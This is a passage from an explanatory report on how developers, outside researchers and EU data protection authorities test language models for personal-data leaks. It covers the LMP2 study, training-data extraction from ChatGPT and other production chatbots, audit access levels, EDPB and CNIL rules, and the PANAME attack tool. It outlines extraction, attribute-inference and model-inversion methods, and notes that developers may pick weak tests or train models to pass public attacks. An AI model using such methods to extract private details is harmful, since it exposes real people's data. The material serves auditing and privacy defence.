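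Firms voluntarily disclose bad news more often than simple disclosure models predict. Smith suggests that some managers want a reputation for candor and that others fear being sued if they stay silent. Fear of lawsuits could therefore lead a developer either to disclose a leak or to conceal it, depending on whether the developer expects more trouble from the leak or from concealing it.

### What a developer can reasonably keep private

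Publishing a full account of a leak test can do harm. If a prompt makes a model output Oldenkamp's number, anyone with access to the model can use the published prompt to get it. Respondents to the CNIL consultation said more generally that instructions for repeating an attack make the attack more likely.

Publishing a test's prompts also makes its results harder to trust. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a benchmark of attempts to get around chatbots' safety rules, warns that once prompts are public, it is harder to show that developers haven't trained their models on them. It recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organizations and authorized reviewers. The same arrangement would suit leak tests, because someone other than the developer could check the prompts without making them public.

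Developers usually withhold much more than the risk of misuse justifies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how outside reviewers who work inside a developer could publish their findings. Under one option, the developer could ask the reviewers to remove sensitive information, but they would keep control of the report. The paper compares this with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which would let a developer redact confidential third-party information and anything security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable.

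Under a rule like that, a developer could withhold Oldenkamp's number and the prompt that produces it. It might also be justified in withholding a list of training passages, which could reveal data it paid for. But nobody could extract a phone number from the number of people tested, the number of attempts per person, the definition of a match or the total number of leaks.

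## What can people outside the company test, and what access do they need?

Anyone who can use a developer's chatbot can test it for leaks, even if the developer keeps its own tests private. Outsiders have found real leaks with only black-box access. Without more access, they find it much harder to show that a model doesn't leak or to work out where a correct answer came from.

### What people can find out about themselves

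Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a browser tool called LMP2 that lets people test what a model associates with their name. It works in five steps:

1. The user enters their full name, picks three of 50 traits and types in the true answers.
2. The tool cuts each answer down to its first two characters and adds 20 random two-character fragments.
3. It puts each fragment at the end of up to five differently worded sentences, such as "Marta Oldenkamp's eye color is br", and asks the model to complete the last word. One true answer leads to about 105 prompts.
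4. It repeats the prompts with "this person" in place of the name, to discount answers that the model would give for anyone.
5. It shows the answers that the model linked most strongly to the name, with a confidence score. The score measures how consistently the model gives one answer, not how often it is right.

The researchers first surveyed 155 EU residents, who did not use the LMP2 tool and were most concerned about a model producing their phone number, place of residence or medical condition. Another 303 EU residents then used LMP2 to test OpenAI's GPT-4o. They judged its first answer correct 45 percent of the time overall, and at least 60 percent of the time for 11 traits.

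| Trait | Share correct | Number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 101 |
| Number of people killed | 88% | 7 |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 51 |
| Native language | 77% | 43 |
| Eye color | 72% | 39 |
| Hair color | 72% | 31 |
| Facial hair | 71% | 10 |
| Awards received | 67% | 2 |
| Languages spoken | 63% | 19 |
| Country of citizenship | 62% | 18 |
| Place of education | 60% | 6 |

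A correct guess about a trait does not show that the model memorized anything about the person. The second row is the clearest example, because almost everyone has killed nobody and a model that always answers "0" will nearly always be right. A model can also guess from the name, since a first name often reveals someone's sex and a surname can suggest their native language. Accuracy was 50.3 percent for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4 percent for those who thought it didn't.

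Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o did more than name the most common answer, because it also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the tool may have revealed part of the answer, since a blue-eyed user's prompts include the fragment "bl", which makes "blue" easy to guess. The random fragments all contain a vowel, so "bl" appears only when it begins the user's own answer. The comparison with "this person" should correct for some of this, but perhaps not all, because LMP2 gives more weight to how often an answer appears than to its probability.

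GPT-4o was also right more often about details that participants had seen or put online (60.8 percent) than about other details (32.2 percent). That could be a sign of memorization, but it could also be because some details, such as people's sex, are easy to guess and usually online. Occupations are harder to guess. Of the 30 people who tested theirs, 25 said it was online, and GPT-4o got only two right.

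Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues list four possible sources of a correct answer in a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026). The model may have memorized a record about the person, inferred the trait from clues in the prompt, combined indirect clues from its training data or relied on what is common in the population. They conclude that nobody can tell from the output alone which of these produced the answer.

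The study provides very little evidence about the details people worry about most. Only four participants tested their phone number and nine a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of them right. Even if GPT-4o could give the right phone number for half of all users, a test of four people would find no correct answers about 6 percent of the time. LMP2 is also poorly suited to phone numbers, because its prompts ask for a missing word and often produce only the start of a longer answer.

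Participants considered only 4 percent of the outputs privacy violations, but 72 percent said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them. These answers are compatible because most people had tested fairly harmless traits, and someone can want control over a record without feeling harmed by what it currently contains.

To check whether a chatbot would reveal her phone number, Oldenkamp could ask for it in several ways, with web search turned off and without typing any part of the number. Ten correct digits would be very unlikely to be a guess, but she could learn little from a wrong answer or a refusal. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted recommended that users record the date, the model version, the exact prompts and how consistently the answer appears. Those records would make a complaint to the developer easier to check.

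### What researchers have recovered from deployed chatbots

In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities attacked ChatGPT and recovered some of its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that they spent about $200 on queries and obtained more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9 percent contained real, memorized ones. Because these outputs came from an attack, ordinary users would have seen such details much less often.

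The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so they compared the outputs with a collection of nine terabytes of public web text. When they checked 494 outputs by hand, they found 150 that matched pages on the web, but only 70 that matched their collection.

The researchers found the weakness in July, told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. They thanked OpenAI for helping to reduce the problem. But blocking one kind of attack doesn't remove the memorized text from the model, so another attack may still extract it.

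Outside teams have continued to extract training data from commercial models. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10 percent or less.

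A famous novel is not personal data, and it probably appears in the training data far more often than Oldenkamp's number does. The result still helps in interpreting developers' tests, because an average over hundreds of thousands of documents can stay very low even if the model can recite most of one book.

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four developers in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot, though it may have retired the model for other reasons. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

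### What black-box access cannot show

The 2023 study also measured how much an ordinary black-box test can miss. The researchers took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already produced, gave it the beginning of each and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5 percent exactly. A related OpenAI model that had not been trained for conversation completed 75 percent of the same passages. An auditor who ran only the first test would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorized almost none of them.

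The researchers suggest that outsiders might have had little trouble auditing the base model behind ChatGPT if OpenAI had released it. Access to the base model can therefore be more useful for a leak test than many extra queries to the finished chatbot.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give more general reasons why black-box tests fall short. A model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so testers can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out. They also can't test the model separately from the filters around it, so they can't tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal.

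A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because querying a system gives more direct evidence of how it behaves than reading documents about it. Black-box tests are also easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and carry less risk of exposing a company's secrets.

The two papers mostly agree, since a minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient. For leaks of personal data, which kind of access works better depends on the source of the leak. Black-box access to the full product is well suited to testing whether an assistant repeats a stored medical detail to the wrong person, but it is a poor way to find out how many phone numbers the model has memorized.

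### What each further level of access adds

| Access | What it adds to a leak test | What the tester still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Proof that the product can reveal a particular item | Whether other prompts would reveal more, and often where a correct answer came from |
| Token probabilities | Detection of leaks too rare to appear in a few attempts | Whether the item was in the training data, and how often |
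| Weights and gradients | Tuned probes, tests without the product's filters, and further training to bring out hidden memorization | The same |
| Searchable training data | Random samples, counts of copies, and a control group of people who are absent from the data | How the product handles memory, documents and tools |
| Internal records | Details of earlier tests, known leaks and attempted fixes | Whether the developer's tests missed anything |

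The VaultGemma retest showed that having the weights doesn't make up for lacking the training data. An auditor with a searchable training set and token probabilities could compare how often a passage appears in the set with how likely the model is to produce it, even without the weights.

Developers have reasonable objections to handing over a model's weights, which are valuable, or its training data, which may include licensed text and people's private details. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors access while the weights and data stay on the developer's computers. In one, the auditor writes a test using a mock model and mock data, then sends the program to the developer, which runs it on the real model and data. In another, the auditor works in a secure room at the company. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already work on site at nuclear facilities.

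For a leak test, the auditor's program could pick 10,000 people at random from the training data, count how often each person's phone number appears there, and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. Only the totals would need to leave the room. The auditor would also have to check that the model in the room is the one the public uses, for example by comparing its responses with those of the public service.

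Some risks remain even in a secure room. Casper and colleagues point out that some audit outputs could help someone reconstruct a model's weights, so a developer needs a way to object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute. The same process is needed for personal data, because auditors who could search for one name at a time without limits could use the search tool to look people up.

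Casper and colleagues suggest borrowing confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules from financial auditing. The confidentiality clauses should cover phone numbers and trade secrets but let auditors publish how many leaks they found and how they tested for them.

### Protecting the testers and the people in the test

A good leak test can look like an attack to the developer, because the tester sends thousands of automated prompts designed to make the model reveal private details. If the company responds by closing the account or threatening to sue, researchers may avoid the tests that matter most. A safe harbor is the company's commitment not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

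*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls on developers to protect independent researchers and set up better ways to receive their reports. It introduces the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes standard report forms, rewards for people who find flaws, and centers that pass reports to every affected developer. The published version of that paper, *Position*, also proposes rules of engagement for researchers.

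A coordination center would have helped with the book extractions. One general approach worked to some degree on models from four companies, and the researchers had to notify each company themselves. Other developers' models may have had the same weakness, but nobody had tested them.

The usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw comes from software security, where a company can often fix the flaw with an update. A developer may be able to filter a memorized phone number out of responses within 90 days, but not remove it from the model. Anyone reporting a leak should therefore ask whether the developer has removed the data or only blocked the prompt.

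Testers also have to protect the people whose data they use. Invented people are the safest subjects, but a tester can't add them to the training data of a model that has already been trained. The next best choice is volunteers who test their own details, as in the LMP2 study. The LMP2 tool didn't store users' answers, but it had to send their names and the first two characters of each answer to OpenAI. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their method doesn't protect users from the model's provider.

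Tests that look for strangers' data need stricter rules. Testers should choose a service that doesn't train on their prompts, because any personal data in those prompts could otherwise end up in the next model. They should check phone numbers against existing records rather than by calling people. Hashing a list of phone numbers with a standard function provides little protection, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for matches. It is better to encrypt the list, limit who can open it, and delete it after the test.

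### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still be lenient with a developer that pays for the audit. The best evidence that payment matters comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator there on the experiment (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

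The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify those who filed false reports, and no auditor could inspect the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four changes:

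- The plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's measurements in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to file such a false report. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved the most.

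Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the system and not simply from better auditors. But the researchers introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. A law that only stopped AI developers from choosing their auditors might achieve much less.

Leak tests would also be harder to double-check than pollution readings. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. A second team could repeat a leak test only if it used the same model version and test settings. Otherwise, a different result might mean that the first auditor was dishonest or that the second used better prompts. Regulators would need a standard method before they could tie auditors' pay to accuracy.

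Access can also make an auditor dependent on a developer, even if the developer doesn't pay the auditor. Casper and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. An auditor who wants access again therefore has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

### Do new audits of leading AI companies cover privacy?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could operate outside their developers' control. The assessment did not cover leaks of personal data. METR's published proposal for informing the public about the risks of AI development is also about loss of control.

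METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A privacy auditor would need at least the right to tell readers when a developer had removed evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it.

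These assessments show that leading developers will sometimes let outsiders examine confidential information. A similar arrangement could cover personal data if auditors could also search the training set and test the base model. For now, privacy testing is developing separately, through data protection authorities such as France's CNIL, with its PANAME auditing project.

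## What must a developer show a data protection authority?

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority in the EU can order a company to hand over information, whereas METR needed the AI companies' agreement to examine them. What a developer must have ready depends largely on whether it claims that its model is anonymous, meaning that nobody could reasonably use the model to obtain personal data about the people in its training data. The GDPR doesn't cover an anonymous model, though it still covers collecting the data and training the model. Claiming anonymity can therefore spare a developer a lot of work, and leak tests are a large part of the evidence for that claim.

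### The test for an anonymous model

In September 2024, Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The authorities had no common position. The answer, in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), was no. An authority has to judge each model separately, and should accept the claim only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

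- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, for example by computing with its weights
- that someone could obtain such data from the model's responses, on purpose or by accident.

The opinion requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but gives no number. The authority must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost, the time, the available technology and what other information people could get. The authority must also consider people who were never supposed to have the model. An authority may ask for less testing of a model that only a few employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

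Some models can't be anonymous because they are designed to provide personal data they were trained on. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it.

A leak test alone can hardly satisfy the requirement to protect every person. Suppose a developer trains a model on data containing the details of 100 million people, tests a random million of them, and finds no leaks. By the rule of three, up to 300 people could still be exposed. The developer would need further reason to believe that nobody is exposed, such as differential privacy with a limit that holds for each person.

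The EDPB tells authorities to check that a model's outputs do not relate to the people in its training data. Under a literal reading, a general-purpose chatbot fails this check if it correctly names a mayor who appears in that data. Nearly every large chatbot can name some politicians, so on this reading developers can realistically claim anonymity mainly for narrower models, such as one that sorts medical images.

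The EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred about someone. Most leak tests count only true items, so they cover less than the law does.

Output filters can make it harder to obtain personal data by asking a chatbot for it, but the EDPB wants the assessment to consider direct access to the model, where the filters may be absent. The developer therefore needs to show more than that the finished chatbot refuses such requests.

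### The evidence, and what happens without it

The EDPB names six kinds of attack that a developer could test against. Three are membership inference, regurgitation (the model repeating its training data) and attribute inference (working out a missing detail about a known person). The other three are exfiltration, model inversion and reconstruction, which are all ways of recovering training data from a model. Passing a test for one attack is evidence only that the model resists that attack. Authorities should look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests.

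The EDPB would also like the developer's file to contain:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the decision that none was necessary
- the advice of the company's data protection officer
- the steps taken to make identification less likely, source by source, and the kinds of attacker they assume
- theoretical reasons to expect resistance, such as the amount of training data relative to the number of weights
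- reports on the tests, stating who ran them, when, how and how extensively, with the results
- what the developer told the companies that use the model about the remaining risks.

The test reports would include many of the details that developers don't publish. In its report on Gemma 3, Google doesn't state how many memorized passages it scanned for personal data, but an authority could ask for the number.

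The EDPB says a developer can't merely assert that its model is anonymous. If the authority can't confirm from the file that the developer took effective measures to anonymize the model, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule, which requires companies to be able to show that they comply. It doesn't have to extract personal data from the model first. The authority should then consider whether the developer has complied with the rest of the GDPR, including the requirement to have a legal basis for using the data.

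A failed anonymity claim doesn't by itself make the training unlawful. If the authority finds the training was unlawful, it can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the use of the data or order the developer to delete part of the dataset. If deleting only part isn't possible, it can order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

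A company that uses another firm's model has duties too. It should check, in as much depth as the risks call for, that the developer did not use personal data unlawfully to build the model. The company therefore has less to gain from not asking how the model was built.

### The French guidance

France's authority, CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure. It announced its final recommendations on AI development in July 2025, and a decision chart from the same month (CNIL, 2025) sets out the steps. The developer first asks whether the training data contains personal data and, if so, whether the model's purpose is to provide it. If that is not its purpose, the developer should in most cases attack its own model to find out how likely it is that someone could identify people from each type of data. If the likelihood is insignificant for every type, the model is presumed anonymous. Otherwise,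 the GDPR applies to it.

In a checklist, CNIL (2026) asks for leak results by type of data, in as much detail as possible, so a single leak rate for the whole model is not enough. A developer that found almost no leaked phone numbers would still have to report on email addresses.

CNIL's guidance *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (English version, 2026) lists signs that a developer needs to run attack tests. They include names or exact birth dates in the training data, duplicated records, unusual records, a large number of weights relative to the data, fine-tuning on personal data and training without differential privacy. One sign can be enough to require a test. The absence of all of them doesn't prove that a test is unnecessary, because the model may still have memorized data. In one of CNIL's examples, an organization that trains a large language model on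 huge, unmodified web datasets has to test it.

CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. If an attack extracts personal data, the developer must identify the type of data. It may then stop testing and treat every type of personal data in the training set as extractable. A developer that accepts that the GDPR applies can therefore end this analysis after one successful attack, but one that claims its model is anonymous has to continue testing.

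A developer can build a model that isn't anonymous into a system whose safeguards prevent extraction of personal data, and in some cases the use of that system then falls outside the GDPR. CNIL requires attack tests in all such cases. It also recommends giving users enough of the documentation to verify the claim, or publishing it. For a model that the developer considers anonymous in itself, sharing the analysis is only good practice.

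All of these are self-assessments. The developer chooses and runs the tests, writes the analysis and keeps it in case an authority asks for it. Nobody has to approve the analysis before the model is released. Neither the opinion nor the guidance is law, but a developer that ignores them will find it harder to convince an authority.

### Impact assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR also requires developers to carry out a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people, whether or not they claim that their model is anonymous. The developer must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks and the measures against them.

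Article 35 doesn't mention leak tests or require the developer to publish the assessment. The assessment comes before training, when there is no model to test. At that stage the developer can plan canaries, remove duplicates and decide which tests to run, but the results have to go into a later update. Article 35 requires a review when the risk changes, and finding that a model reproduces phone numbers from its training data would be a good reason for one. If the assessment shows a high risk that the developer can't reduce, the developer must consult the authority before going ahead.

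### PANAME

CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) explains that the authority decided to help build a testing tool because research on attacks was scattered, the available code needed a lot of work before companies could use it, and there was no standard way to program the tests. CNIL leads the project and provides the legal framework. PEReN, a French government unit with expertise in digital platforms, is mainly responsible for writing the software, and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks. A research project led by Inria, the national computer science institute, provides scientific direction.

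Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, dates the first version to December 7, 2026. It is free and open source. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, it divides an audit into five steps:

1. Connect to the model. PANAME works with online interfaces in OpenAI's format, with models stored in a common file format for running them locally (GGUF), and with some classifiers.
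2. Set up the data for the test.
3. Run the attacks, with black-box or white-box access.
4. Calculate measures of the risk.
5. Generate a report.

CNIL's call for testers describes three families of attack, including membership inference and attribute inference. In attribute inference, the attacker knows some facts about a person, such as their age, sex and postcode, and wants to work out another, such as their income. The attacker tries one income after another and notes where the model becomes most confident. If it is much more confident at €80,000 than at €20,000, the higher figure may be correct. This test needs a control group too, because the model may have learned only that the neighborhood is rich.

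The last family is reconstruction, also called model inversion. In CNIL's example, the attacker gives a face recognition model an image of random noise and asks how likely it is to show Monsieur Dupont. The gradient shows which pixels to lighten or darken to raise that likelihood. After many small changes, the noise turns into a blurred but recognizable picture of his face.

For a chatbot, none of these is as direct as discoverable extraction. CNIL's guidance lists regurgitation tests separately for models that generate content. A chatbot developer should therefore include a regurgitation test in its audit, using PANAME or another tool.

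Before PANAME's release, CNIL invited organizations in the EU to test it, without pay, on their own models. About thirty companies did so. The trial was meant to improve the software, not to inspect the companies.

CNIL also warned the volunteers that a leak test can itself count as processing personal data. They had to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment, limit access to authorized people and make no decisions about individuals based on the results. The same concern applies to any developer whose test extracts personal data, because the developer then has a list of real people's details and the prompts that reveal them.

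According to Data Governance Signal, PANAME's makers caution that a test that finds no leaks can't definitively rule them out. The EDPB takes a similar position on models that withstand known attacks. A developer can include a PANAME report in its file as evidence, but the report doesn't certify that the model is anonymous.

The tool may also affect what the law requires. In CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), some respondents to the authority's consultation argued that extraction can be expensive and require rare skills, so that only a few specialists could manage it, and that an attacker often can't tell whether an extracted detail is true. If so, some attacks may not be among the means that people are reasonably likely to use. But free software makes attacks cheaper for everyone, not only for developers testing their own models. A developer that concluded in 2025 that an attack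 was too difficult to matter may need to reconsider.

### Other laws and cases

CNIL's *AI system development* explains that the EU's AI Act applies alongside the GDPR when a developer uses personal data to build an AI system. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but it doesn't specifically require a test for leaks of personal data. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These evaluations could cover memorization, but they don't have to.

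In November 2025, the Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed wording, information is personal data for a company only if that company has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The EDPB's test also counts means that other people could use. The change would probably matter little for a leaked name and phone number, because anyone who can get them out of the model can identify the owner. It could matter more for indirect clues that only a company with other records could trace to someone.

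The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has been drafting guidelines on privacy and language models. Such guidelines don't bind developers.

In the best-known enforcement case, Italy's authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI over ChatGPT in December 2024, which OpenAI contested. The authority said OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying a suitable legal basis, had not informed people properly, had failed to report a data breach and had no adequate age checks. An authority can establish all of these without testing what the model has memorized, so the case reveals little about leak tests.

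California passed two laws on this in 2024. AB 1008 made clear that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, which is close to the EDPB's view. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Neither law requires a developer to measure how much personal information its model will reveal.

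| Law or proposal | Does it require a leak test? | Must the developer publish the result? | Is there an outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, if the developer claims that its model is anonymous | In most cases, according to CNIL | No, though CNIL encourages sharing the analysis | An authority may check |
| GDPR Article 35, impact assessments | Not specifically | No | An authority may check; the developer must consult it if a high risk remains |
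| EU AI Act | Not specifically | No | The Commission may evaluate general-purpose models |
| Digital Omnibus, proposed definition of personal data | No | No | No new check |
| Council of Europe draft guidelines | No binding duty | No binding duty | No binding duty |
| California's AB 1008 and AB 2013 | No | No, only a summary of the training data | No check of leaks |

### Better tests, or tests designed to pass?

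The duty to document is an improvement because a developer could otherwise stay silent about its tests and appear never to have run any. Under the EDPB's opinion, a developer that hasn't tested will usually struggle to support a claim that its model is anonymous. Developers also have to record choices that a published result can hide. In the earlier invented example, a complete file would show the authority the first result and all seven changes to the test.

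But the developer writes the file, and one successful attack can defeat its claim, so it has a reason to choose weak attacks. Using a standard tool doesn't prevent weak testing. In PANAME's second step, the user sets up the data, so a developer could pick people whose details occur only once in the training data, run every attack correctly and still get a misleadingly low figure. Developers can also train a model to resist the particular attacks in a public library.

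The duty is weakest for the models that most people use. If developers of general-purpose chatbots can't plausibly claim that their models are anonymous, they don't need a thorough test to support that claim. The GDPR still requires them to keep personal data secure and respond to people's requests, and CNIL expects the likelihood of extraction to guide how they do so. Those duties give developers some reason to measure leaks, but they are less specific than the test for anonymity. Developers also don't have to tell Oldenkamp the results, which can stay in their own files.

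How much the duty improves testing will probably depend on how often authorities repeat the tests. An authority could do this at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. It would take a sample of the files it receives, choose new people from the training data and run the attacks again with prompts the developer hasn't seen. PANAME would make this easier because both sides could use the same software and settings, and the developer would then find it hard to blame the method for a large difference in results.
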